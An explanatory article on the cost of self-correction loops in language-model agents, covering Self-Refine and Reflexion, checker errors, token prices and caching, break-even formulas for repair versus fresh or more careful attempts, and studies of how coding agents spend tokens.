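# Self-correction in language-model agents: when repairing errors costs more than a more careful first attempt

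## What is a self-correction loop, and how is its cost counted?

In a self-correction loop, a language model writes an answer, a check tests it for faults, and the model revises it based on the results. This repeats until an answer passes or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds. Language-model agents, which are programs that let a model use tools such as a file editor or a command line, use these loops constantly, especially for writing software. Each round takes time and costs money. The same computation could instead be used for a more careful first answer or a second answer written from scratch, but papers that propose new correction methods have often not compared them with these alternatives.

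### One task, from draft to revision

Suppose a user asks an agent for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers (the middle value when the list is sorted), or nothing if the list is empty. The model thinks about the request, then writes a draft that sorts the list and returns the element halfway along. Everything the model has written so far, including its planning and reasoning, belongs to the *first attempt*.

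The agent now runs two tests. The draft correctly returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, but it returns 3 instead of 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4. The tests are the *checker*, the part of the loop that determines whether an answer is acceptable. The agent sends the draft and the failed test back to the model, which adds a line that averages the two middle values when the list has an even length. Both tests now pass, so the loop ends after one *repair round*, a cycle in which a failed answer and feedback go back to the model for a new version. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, describe the same cycle of generating, validating and repairing as the general form of many software-engineering tools, which typically cap the number of rounds so that a loop cannot run forever or alternate between two faulty versions.

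After the failure, the agent could instead have discarded the draft and sent the model the original request again, without any information about what went wrong. This is called *resampling*, and it is the main alternative to repair.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine, one of two 2023 methods that established the usual form of the loop, needs only one model and no extra training. Using a separate prompt for each step, the model writes an answer, criticises it, and rewrites it in light of the criticism. The last two steps then repeat. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran the method with three rounds of criticism, which takes seven model calls, one for the draft and two for each round. The model receives no test results or other outside information, so this is pure *self-criticism*.

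*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that turns a failure into a short note about what to do differently. The note goes into a memory, and the Actor tries again with the memory in its prompt. The memory usually holds one to three notes because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

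In one Reflexion example, an agent in a simulated household had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and tried to use a lamp that was not there. It then wrote a reflection saying that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the next trial, starting from a fresh copy of the room, it did so and finished the task. This form of Reflexion is between repair and resampling, because the agent starts over but keeps a lesson from the failed attempt. For programming tasks, the method is closer to ordinary repair, since the next prompt contains the previous code and its test results as well as the reflection.

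The Evaluator also varied by task. For the household tasks, Shinn and colleagues tried both a language model's verdict and a simple rule that triggered a reflection when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. For question answering, they compared each answer with the correct one, which someone with a real question does not have. For code, the model wrote its own tests from the task description, and the program discarded any that were not valid Python and kept at most six.

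### Where feedback comes from, and what a checker misses

These variations matter because a revision cannot be better informed than the feedback it is based on. That feedback may be only the model's own assessment, with no outside check. Asked to criticise the median function, the model might identify the problem with even-length lists, or it might praise the function and suggest clearer variable names.

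A raw external error gives the model new information about the program. It might be a failed test ("Expected 2.5, got 3"), a compiler error or a rejected database query. The model still has to work out the cause, and may have to do so from several pages of mostly irrelevant output.

*Structured feedback* puts the diagnosis into a fixed form. For the median function, it might give the error type (wrong value), the location (the return statement) and the violated rule (an even-length list needs the mean of its two middle values). If a formal tool computes the diagnosis, the feedback is also *symbolic*. For example, if the draft had returned text where its declaration specified a number, a type checker could have reported the line, the declared type and the actual type without running the function. These categories overlap in practice. Compiler errors often include a line number and an error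 code already, and Reflexion has the model write an opinion about raw test results. A model can also fill in the fields by guessing, so a fixed form doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is correct.

The checker can also miss errors. The revised median function passed both tests, but it crashes on an empty list, where the user wanted it to return nothing. Neither test covers that case, so the loop stopped with an incorrect program. Kiecker and colleagues caution that the compiling and testing in their own experiments may not capture whether a program does what its user meant.

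Shinn and colleagues measured how often this happened when GPT-4 wrote its own tests. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of small Python problems, 16.3% were. With the same loop, a program that passed its tests was therefore about twelve times as likely to be wrong on MBPP as on HumanEval, even though GPT-4 solved about 80% of the problems in each benchmark with a single answer.

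Faulty tests also reject good code. Shinn and colleagues' table implies that, among programs that failed the self-written tests, about 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct. A false acceptance ends the loop early, which saves computation but leaves the user with a wrong answer. A false rejection triggers an unnecessary repair round and puts working code at risk. Shinn and colleagues preferred false rejections, reasoning that the model may recognise a bad test and leave its code alone. A *sound* checker never accepts a wrong answer, but it can enforce only the requirements that someone has written down.

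### Tokens and their prices

The usual unit of cost is the *token*, a fragment of text. One token is roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, according to *Pricing*, the price list of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Laboratories charge more for text that a model writes (*output*) than for text that it reads (*input*). Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that output costs more because the model has to produce it one token at a time.

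Output includes text that the user may never see. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and Google states in its price list that the output price covers "thinking tokens". A model that reasons for 5,000 tokens before writing a ten-line function has therefore made an expensive first attempt.

Input grows because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent has to send the earlier text again each time. In the coding agent that Bai and colleagues studied, every round carried forward the whole history of instructions, file contents, earlier drafts and test output unchanged. If a conversation starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each round, the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first call, 3,000 on the second and 4,000 on the third. That makes 9,000 tokens of input for a text 4,000 tokens long.

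To soften this, laboratories offer *caching*. The provider stores its processing of text that the model has already read and charges much less when the same text comes round again. In October 2026 Anthropic listed these prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the model it offered for long coding jobs:

| Kind of token | In the median task | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | The request and the test report, on first reading | $4.00 |
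| Cache write, valid for five minutes | The same text, stored for the next round | $5.00 |
| Cache read | The request, read again during repair | $0.20 |
| Output | The reasoning, the draft and the revision | $20.00 |

An output token thus cost as much as 100 cache reads. For Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model released later in the autumn, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for input, $40 for output and the same $0.20 for cache reads, so an output token cost as much as 200 cache reads. Other laboratories' discounts are smaller. At its short-context rates for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI charged $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, so a cached token cost a tenth as much as a fresh one, compared with a twentieth for Opus 5.5.

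The cost of a repair round depends heavily on caching. Suppose 20,000 tokens of instructions and project files are already cached. The failed draft and the test report add 1,000 tokens of new input, and the model writes a 1,000-token revision. At Opus 5.5 prices, the round costs 2.9 cents: 0.4 for rereading the cached material, 0.5 for storing the new input and 2 for the revision. Without caching, it costs 10.4 cents, including 8.4 for reading the input. The cache can also expire, so if the tests take longer than five minutes to run, the developer may have to pay the cache-writing price for everything again in the next round, unless they have paid $8 per million tokens for storage that lasts an hour.

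### Comparing at equal cost

Every round of self-correction adds tokens, so an improvement over the first draft is weaker evidence that the loop works than it seems. Seven calls to a model ought to do better than one, whatever the calls contain. Mirzaei, who credits the argument to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, says the fair comparison is with the result of using those seven calls for seven independent attempts.

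For questions with a short, definite answer, the standard way to use more tokens without reflection is *self-consistency*. The model answers the same question several times, choosing its words with some randomness, and the program returns the most common answer. Mirzaei tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 150 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A single answer took 297 tokens and was right 70.1% of the time, while a vote among sixteen answers took 4,749 tokens and was right 80.9% of the time.

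An *equal-cost comparison* plots this baseline as a curve of accuracy against tokens used. Mirzaei generated sixteen answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure the accuracy and token count of a vote at several sizes up to sixteen. A correction method should be compared with the vote that uses the same number of tokens. Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens per question in this setting, about as many as six independent answers, and a vote using that many tokens was right 78.3% of the time. A correction method that used as many tokens and reached 75% would beat a single answer at 70%, but voting would have been a better use of those tokens.

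Voting needs answers that a program can compare for equality. Two correct median functions may share hardly a line, and two good summaries of a report will never match. For code with tests the natural baseline is resampling: draw fresh programs until one passes. Researchers score this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent answers is correct. If each answer to a task has probability *p* of being right, then

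pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If *p* is 30%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 83%. The formula applies to a single task, so using a benchmark average for *p* can mislead. If the model solves half the tasks with probability 60% and can never solve the rest, its average is still 30%, but pass@5 is only about 49%. Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the *k*. If the checker accepts wrong programs, the user's chance of ending up with a correct one is lower than pass@k.

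The result of an equal-cost comparison can still depend on how cost is defined. Mirzaei counted only output tokens, partly because this favours loops. A repair prompt includes the failed answer and the criticism, while a fresh attempt needs only the question, so leaving out input tokens hides more of a loop's cost. Best-of-N, one of the methods tested, has the model write eight answers and then read all eight to pick the best. Best-of-N read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. On GSM8K problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it trailed voting by 7.7 points at equal output and by 9.1 points when input tokens were also counted.

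Mirzaei judges that counting money gives nearly the same ranking as counting output, because output makes up most of the bill. That is plausible for short mathematics problems but not for coding agents with long histories, where Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite their low price. Discounts also affect the comparison. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait for batch processing, and a developer can submit ten independent attempts as one batch, whereas a repair loop would have to wait for a batch to come back before starting each new round. Fresh attempts also finish sooner if there is enough hardware to run them all at once, because a third revision cannot begin until the second has failed.

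## When does repair cost more than a better first attempt?

Whether repair is worth its cost depends mainly on four numbers: the cost of a first attempt (*C*), the probability that it succeeds (*p*), the cost of a repair round (*c*) and the probability that a round fixes the answer (*r*). The model below combines them. It is an illustration, not a published result, but its main calculation also appears in *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer.

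### The break-even point

Four assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. Every round has the same chance of success, every round costs the same, the checker never accepts a wrong answer, and the loop continues until an answer passes. A failed answer then needs 1/*r* rounds on average, just as a die needs six throws on average to show a six. Only a share 1 − *p* of tasks need any repair, so

expected repair spending = (1 − *p*)*c*/*r*.

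Suppose a first attempt costs *C* and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose also that a repair round succeeds 40% of the time and costs 2*C*, because the model has to read the failed draft and reason about what went wrong. Repairing a failed attempt then takes 2.5 rounds on average, which costs 5*C*. Since 40% of tasks need repair, the average repair cost across all tasks is 2*C*, twice the cost of the first attempt.

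Now suppose that the model could plan or reason for longer before answering. This careful attempt costs *m* times as much as the ordinary one and succeeds with probability *q*. It adds (*m* − 1)*C* to every task and spares a share *q* − *p* of them a repair bill of *c*/*r*. It is therefore cheaper overall when

(*m* − 1)*C* < (*q* − *p*)*c*/*r*.

If the careful attempt succeeds 80% of the time, the most it can cost before repair becomes the better buy depends on how well repair works:

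| Chance that a repair round succeeds | Average rounds after a failure | Careful attempt pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5*C* |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2*C* |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.5*C* |

The same reasoning applies to starting again after a failure. If a fresh attempt would succeed with probability *f*, repair uses fewer tokens per correct answer, on average, only when *r*/*c* is greater than *f*/*C*. In the example, repair gives a 20% chance of success for every *C* tokens, so starting again uses fewer tokens unless *f* is below 20%. That condition is difficult for repair to meet, although *f* will usually be lower than *p* because a failed first attempt suggests that the task is hard. Seeing the failed answer does not always help either, and *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that it lowered the share of problems solved by small code models.

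*SkillSmith* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that keep a library of reusable skills. It compares repairing several skills separately with making one repair that fixes them all. If each successful repair removes only one fault, three faults take three times as many rounds as one, or 7.5 rounds on average at *r* = 40%. This makes rewriting the whole answer more attractive.

### The cost of rereading

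Because an agent resends its history, each repair round costs more than the last. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, answers of 500 and error reports of 300, every call reads 800 tokens more than the one before. A first attempt and four repairs therefore read

1,000 + 1,800 + 2,600 + 3,400 + 4,200 = 13,000 tokens.

Five fresh attempts use 5,000 input tokens. The repair loop's total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so after ten calls it has taken in 46,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for ten fresh attempts.

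An agent can avoid this growth by dropping the older history. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) sent models only the problem, their latest program and its error message. With the token counts above, a model would then read 8,200 tokens across a first attempt and four repairs. But it may repeat a mistake it can no longer see. In one of Arimbur's runs, Llama 4 Maverick's successive programs gave a wrong result, failed on an undefined name, gave two more wrong results and finally timed out.

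Caching reduces the cost of rereading but does not remove it. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the three approaches would cost:

| | Repair with full history | Repair with latest failure only | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 13,000 | 8,200 | 5,000 |
| Cost without caching | 10.2 cents | 8.3 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Cost with caching | 7.3 cents | 6.9 cents | 5.6 cents |

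Every figure includes 5 cents for the 2,500 tokens in the model's five answers. With caching, the full-history loop reads 8,800 tokens from the cache for less than a fifth of a cent, but storing the prompt and each new answer and error report costs 2.1 cents. Without caching, repair with full history costs 46% more than fresh attempts. Caching reduces the difference to 30%.

Caching also makes the assumption of a constant *c* more reasonable. In this example, the cost of a repair round rises from 1.7 cents in the first round to 2.7 cents in the fourth without caching, but only from 1.4 to 1.5 cents with it.

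These figures assume that the calls run one after another with little delay. Five fresh attempts sent simultaneously cannot share a cached prompt, because Anthropic makes the cache entry available only once the first response has started. The entry's five-minute lifetime also runs from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes leaves about one minute for the tests. Prompts must also meet a minimum length, which is 512 tokens for Opus 5.5 and 1,024 for OpenAI's recent models. The 1,000-token prompt would be too short for OpenAI's cache, so every fresh attempt would be billed at the full input price, while the repair conversation would pass the minimum at its second call.

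In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching in agents that answered research questions by searching the web. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Most of the savings came from a 10,000-token set of instructions that they had loaded into the cache beforehand. Caching the instructions alone saved about as much as caching the whole conversation, so the savings may differ in a repair loop with short instructions and a long history.

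A developer also can't assume that caching is working. Providers reuse stored text only if everything before it is identical, so putting the current time at the top of the prompt prevents reuse. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. Of these, 108 had produced no error. One agent, Hermes-Agent, reassembled its instructions on every turn, which raised its costs by about 75%. OpenAI warns that summarising or shortening the history, even to save tokens, can also prevent reuse from the first changed token onward.

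### Why the bill is hard to predict

Two tasks with the same expected cost can differ widely in what they actually cost. If each repair round succeeds with probability *r*, the number of rounds after a failure has a mean of 1/*r* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*)/*r*. At *r* = 40%, the mean is 2.5 rounds and the standard deviation is 1.9. At *r* = 10%, the mean is 10 rounds and the standard deviation is 9.5. Half of the failures then need no more than seven rounds, but about one in eight needs more than twenty.

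Resending the full history without caching makes the long loops worse, since the late rounds are also the expensive ones. For the example prompt, the expected number of tokens read while repairing one failure is

1,000/*r* + 800/*r*².

The reading comes to 7,500 tokens at *r* = 40% and 90,000 at *r* = 10%, a twelvefold increase when each round of repair is a quarter as likely to succeed.

The average repair cost is enough to budget for thousands of tasks, but anyone running a single task has to allow for a much higher cost. With the original values (*p* = 60%, *r* = 40%, *c* = 2*C*), the repair cost per task has a mean of 2*C* and a standard deviation of about 3.5*C*. Over a hundred independent tasks, the expected total would be 200*C*, with a standard deviation of about 35*C*. A careful attempt can make the total cost more predictable even when it doesn't lower the average. If the careful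 attempt costs 2*C*, its break-even point, the average total is still 3*C* per task, but the standard deviation falls to 2.6*C*, provided the cost of the careful attempt itself is predictable.

### When the remaining problems are the hard ones

The assumption that *r* is constant causes the largest errors when it is false. Suppose that half of the failed answers contain slips, which a round fixes 70% of the time, and half contain misunderstandings, which a round fixes 10% of the time. The first repair round succeeds 40% of the time. Slips take 1.4 rounds on average and misunderstandings take ten, so the overall average is 5.7 rounds, compared with 2.5 if every round succeeded 40% of the time. Expected repair spending rises from 2*C* to 4.6*C*, and a developer who had measured only the first round would have underestimated it by more than half. If the model cannot fix some of the failures,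 a loop with no limit on rounds has an infinite expected cost.

The break-even point for a careful attempt now depends on which failures it prevents. Raising first-attempt success from 60% to 80% removes half of the failures. If those are the slips, the careful attempt is worth at most 1.6*C*, because slips take little work to repair; if they are the misunderstandings, it is worth up to 5*C*. A developer therefore can't predict how much repair a careful attempt will save from the improvement in first-attempt accuracy alone.

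Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, works out how quickly this selection acts when an agent simply starts again after each failure. Half of the tasks in one example have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. The first attempt succeeds half the time. After it, nine in ten of the unsolved tasks are hard ones, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time, even though the agent is no worse than before. In general, if the unsolved tasks have an average success chance μ and a variance *V*, one more failure lowers the average to

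μ − *V*/(1 − μ).

The same thing happens with repair rounds whenever some answers are harder to fix than others. Useful feedback can offset this by raising the chance of success on a particular task.

Huang also applied the idea to recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using GPT-5 on 500 software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved from 59.7% to 70.0%. The average cost per solved task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, but each additional task solved by the second attempt cost $3.02, by the third $6.96, and by the fourth $10.14. The agent received no feedback between attempts, so these are the costs of resampling rather than repair.

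Applying the pass@k formula to a benchmark's average success rate can produce a large error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, succeeds in 27% of attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems, so the formula gives a pass@10 of 96%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates from the model's success rate on each problem that the true figure is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that when a benchmark has many such problems, the share still unsolved falls as a power of the number of attempts, instead of shrinking by a fixed proportion each time. If that power is one half, for example, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

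Models are likely to struggle to repair programs for the same problems where they struggle to write them. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) found that for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the chances of writing a correct program and of repairing a faulty one tend to rise together. Repeated repair also has falling returns in more recent models. In Arimbur's results for Llama 3.3 70B, the first repair round fixed 39% of the failures it received and the fourth fixed 8%.

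### Setting a limit on rounds

In practice a loop needs a limit. With at most *K* repair rounds and a constant *r*, the formulas become

expected repair spending = (1 − *p*)*c*[1 − (1 − *r*)^K]/*r*

final success = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)^K.

With a limit of three rounds and the original values, repair spending falls from 2*C* to 1.6*C*, and 91% of tasks end up solved. At *r* = 10%, spending falls from 8*C* to 2.2*C*, but only 71% of tasks end up solved.

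The limit also lowers the price at which a careful attempt saves tokens, since the loop gives up before it can spend very much. At *r* = 10%, that price drops from 5*C* to 2.1*C*. Looking only at tokens would be misleading here, however, because the careful attempt also raises final success from 71% to 85%. To compare the two properly, one has to put a cost on an unsolved task. Calling it *L*, the careful attempt pays when

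(*m* − 1)*C* < (*q* − *p*){*c*[1 − (1 − *r*)^K]/*r* + *L*(1 − *r*)^K}.

If a person has to take over each unsolved task at a cost of 50*C*, the careful attempt is worth up to 9.4*C*.

The limit on rounds also depends on *L*, the cost of an unsolved task. Another round is worth paying for when its chance of success multiplied by *L* is greater than its cost. Based on Huang's OpenHands figures, someone who valued each solved task at $5 would allow a second attempt but not a third.

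The cost of a round should include the cost of checking its output, which can be substantial if a person does the checking. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, assumes that a user tries at most four times and spends 20 seconds inspecting each image. At its assumed wage of $50 an hour, inspection adds 28 cents to every attempt.

### Errors that the checker misses

No amount of spending on repair will fix an error that the loop doesn't notice. A database query that runs smoothly but returns the wrong rows is a typical example. If the checker catches a share *d* of wrong answers, the final success rate cannot exceed

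*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

If the first attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the checker catches half of the errors, repair can raise the success rate to at most 80%. Even unlimited repair could at best match the success rate of the careful attempt before any repair.

Most loops will finish below the ceiling because a revision can also contain an error that the checker misses. For example, a better checker that catches 80% of errors sets the ceiling at 92%. At *r* = 40%, each repair round has a 40% chance of producing a correct answer, a 12% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, and a 48% chance of leading to another round. About 77% of repair loops therefore end with a correct answer, for an overall success rate of 85%. The expected repair cost is only 1.2*C*, compared with 2*C* for a perfect checker. Part of that saving comes from returning wrong answers to the user, so a low repair cost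 doesn't by itself show that repair is efficient.

Missed errors matter more on hard tasks. Iyengar gives an exact formula for fresh attempts. If an attempt has a probability *a* of being both correct and accepted, and a probability *s* of being accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after *N* attempts is

(*a*/*s*)[1 − (1 − *s*)^N].

More attempts bring this closer to *a*/*s* but never above it. With a checker that accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, the limit is 88% for a task the model solves 60% of the time. For a task it solves 10% of the time, the limit is 36%, so most accepted answers are wrong.

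Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often, and several models could not have matched a single GPT-4o answer even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each accepted wrong program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation. Their experiments used resampling, but a repair loop that relies on the same tests can also accept wrong programs that pass them.

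Self-criticism without a reliable checker has a further drawback: the model may change an answer that was already correct. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes this with two constant probabilities, the chance of keeping a correct answer (*k*) and the chance of correcting a wrong one (*g*). Over many rounds, accuracy approaches

*g*/(1 − *k* + *g*),

whatever the quality of the first draft. If a model keeps 95% of its correct answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, accuracy settles at 80%. A first attempt that is right 60% of the time would improve to 65% after one round, but a careful attempt that is right 90% of the time would fall to 87.5%.

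## Where do an agent's tokens go, and how much does the bill vary?

To choose between repair and a more careful first attempt, you need to estimate the cost of each, but few measurements of working agents give either cost directly. Researchers usually divide a run into stages, such as planning, coding and review, and count the tokens in each. A stage that looks like correction may be only partly repair, since it can include inspecting work that turns out to be sound, finding a fault, rewriting the faulty part and confirming that the new version works.

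### Code review in a simulated company

*Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) traced 30 small software projects, ranging from a Fibonacci number generator to a chess game. Code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average, while writing the initial code took 8.6%. The study used ChatDev, which imitates a software company by giving a language model several roles, such as programmer, reviewer and tester. The roles discuss the project at each stage, from design through to documentation. The model was the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

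| Stage | Projects in which it ran | Average share of tokens when it ran | Average share over all 30 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Coding | 30 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Code completion | 6 | 26.8% | 5.4% |
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 20.1% |

The published averages in the third column add up to 128% because Salim and Khatoonabadi averaged each stage only over the projects where it ran. Code completion, which fills in files that the coding stage left unfinished, has the second-highest average but ran in only six projects. The last column averages code completion and testing over all 30 projects, which brings the total to 100%.

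Across a whole project, 53.9% of the tokens were input, 24.4% were visible output and 21.6% were hidden reasoning. In the coding stage, the model turned a short specification into a complete program, so only 6.9% of the tokens were input, while 58.0% were visible output and 35.1% were reasoning. During review, the agents passed the whole program back and forth, which raised the input share to 51.4%. Documentation had the highest input share, at 80.2%, because the model had to read the program to write a short manual.

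Coding accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the tokens, because nearly all of its tokens are output, which costs more than input. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. At those prices and without caching, initial coding would have accounted for about 15% of the cost and review about 62%, based on the average token shares.

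These figures come from one agent system and one model, and they don't isolate the tokens used for repair. Review ran on every project, so its share includes inspecting drafts that may have needed no changes, as well as the reviewer's comments and the programmer's revisions. The testing stage, which runs the program and fixes whatever stops it from working, averaged only 4% of the tokens. Salim and Khatoonabadi conclude that refining and verifying code takes more tokens than writing it, which is true of ChatDev on these projects. They also call the review conversations highly inefficient, but they did not measure how good the programs would have been without review.

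### Rereading the history

Most professional programming involves changing existing software, which an agent has to understand before it can write any code. Bai and colleagues studied this kind of work using the OpenHands agent and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real GitHub issues. Eight models, most of them released in 2025, attempted each task four times: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. On average, a task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a code-reasoning question answered in a single response, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

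Bai and colleagues divided each Sonnet 4.5 run into five phases and counted the rounds in each phase. A round is one call to the model and the action that follows. The last column of this table shows how different the shares could be if measured in tokens instead of rounds. The calculation assumes that the phases run in order and that each round adds the same amount of text to a history that starts empty.

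| Phase | Work done | Measured share of rounds | Calculated share of tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Planning, reproducing the fault | 10.0% | 1% |
| Explore | Searching and reading code | 30.4% | 15% |
| Fix | Editing and debugging | 33.5% | 38% |
| Validate | Running tests | 16.6% | 27% |
| Closeout | Final checks, cleaning up, summary | 9.5% | 18% |

Late phases take a larger share of tokens than of rounds because the agent has more history to reread by then. Real histories begin with long instructions and can grow quickly while the agent explores, which would make the difference smaller. The fix phase's token count also doesn't measure repair alone, because the phase includes the first edit as well as any later debugging.

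Cached rereading was Sonnet 4.5's largest expense in every phase as well as overall. In one 31-round run, the cost of rereading rose slowly and steadily, while spending jumped when the agent opened files, ran tests, or wrote a script or the final summary. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, storing a 10,000-token test report costs 5 cents, and rereading it in 20 later rounds costs another 4 cents. A long error report can therefore cost almost as much after the repair as during it.

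Other long-running agents show the same pattern. In *Veritas* (2026), agents that wrote checkers for other agents' work read 97.0 million tokens and wrote 2.5 million over 58 tasks, and 93% to 94% of the input came from the cache. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports that 97% of the input tokens in a particle-physics calculation were cache reads, which cut the cost at list prices from about $100,000 to about $18,000.

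Rereading matters less in short loops. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven agent systems running on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Six read more tokens than they wrote. The exception was GPTswarm, which was limited to three cycles in the program-repair tests and so had little history to reread.

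### How much the bill varies

Bai and colleagues found that token use varied widely between tasks and between runs of the same task. Averaged over models and runs, the task that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. When a model attempted the same task four times, its longest run by token count typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in the most extreme case 30 times as many. Tasks that used more tokens also varied more from run to run. Because a twofold difference between runs is common, comparing one run that includes repair with one that doesn't gives little evidence of how many tokens repair uses.

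The more expensive runs were not much more successful. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain this, since they compared runs of the same task. The extra tokens may still have been useful, because an agent that misunderstands the problem early will have more mistakes to undo. Stopping long runs early would save tokens, but it could also cut off some that were about to recover.

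Repeated work accounts for some of the extra cost. In the expensive runs, agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more often. On tasks that all eight models solved, about half of the file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 were repeats, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had fewer. Some repetition is necessary, since repairing a file means editing it again, and an agent may reopen a file to check its change. An agent that keeps returning to the same file without passing more tests is more likely to be stuck.

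Agents also used many tokens on tasks they could not solve. There were 230 tasks that every model solved and 100 that none did. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used up to half a million more tokens per task on the unsolved group than on the solved group, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise when they should give up. A repair loop with no limit on rounds also has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

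Expensive tasks are difficult to identify in advance. SWE-bench Verified includes professional developers' estimates of how long each task would take a person, but these were only weakly related to token use. About 11% of the tasks that developers expected to take more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take less than 15 minutes.

Models did not predict their own token use well either. Bai and colleagues let each model explore the code and run existing tests, then asked it to estimate how many tokens it would use before it started the task. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. With that correlation, a straight-line fit would explain only about 15% of the variation in output tokens between tasks. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens.

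The estimates were sometimes expensive too. An estimate cost about a third as much as the task itself for Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task and still achieved a moderate correlation. Bai and colleagues think such estimates are too inaccurate for setting a price but could warn users about tasks that are likely to be expensive.

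### Finding faults and fixing them

Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) measured the tokens used for checking code separately from those used for fixing it, in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*. The figures for the ChatDev review stage and Bai and colleagues' fix phase don't separate the two. The researchers collected 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that coding agents had written for 246 public projects. Four agents reviewed each pull request, one each for security, performance, design and logic. A fifth agent then received all their comments and tried to resolve them in a single pass.

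Reviewing the work for faults took about 85% of the tokens, and fixing them took about 15%. The median share for review was 84.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 86.2% with Qwen3.6-35B and 85.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.

Much of this imbalance comes from having four reviewers and only one fixing agent. If all five had used the same number of tokens, review would have taken 80% of the total. It took 85%, so the average reviewer used about 1.4 times as many tokens as the fixing agent. With only one reviewer and the same amount of fixing, review would have taken about 59%, although one reviewer would probably make fewer comments, leaving less to fix. The fixing agent also had nothing to do when the reviewers made no comments, which happened for 6% of the changes with DeepSeek and about 18% with each of the other two models. No agent reviewed the fixes, and repeating the full review after every revision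 would use even more tokens on checking.

Checking and fixing also use many tokens for different reasons. A reviewer has to read enough of the program to judge a change, even if the change is correct. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues rated the changed files with CodeHealth, a commercial 1-to-10 measure of how easy code is to maintain. Reviewers took more turns and used more tokens on lower-scoring code, but they did not write more comments. Each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer total tokens for review and fixing.

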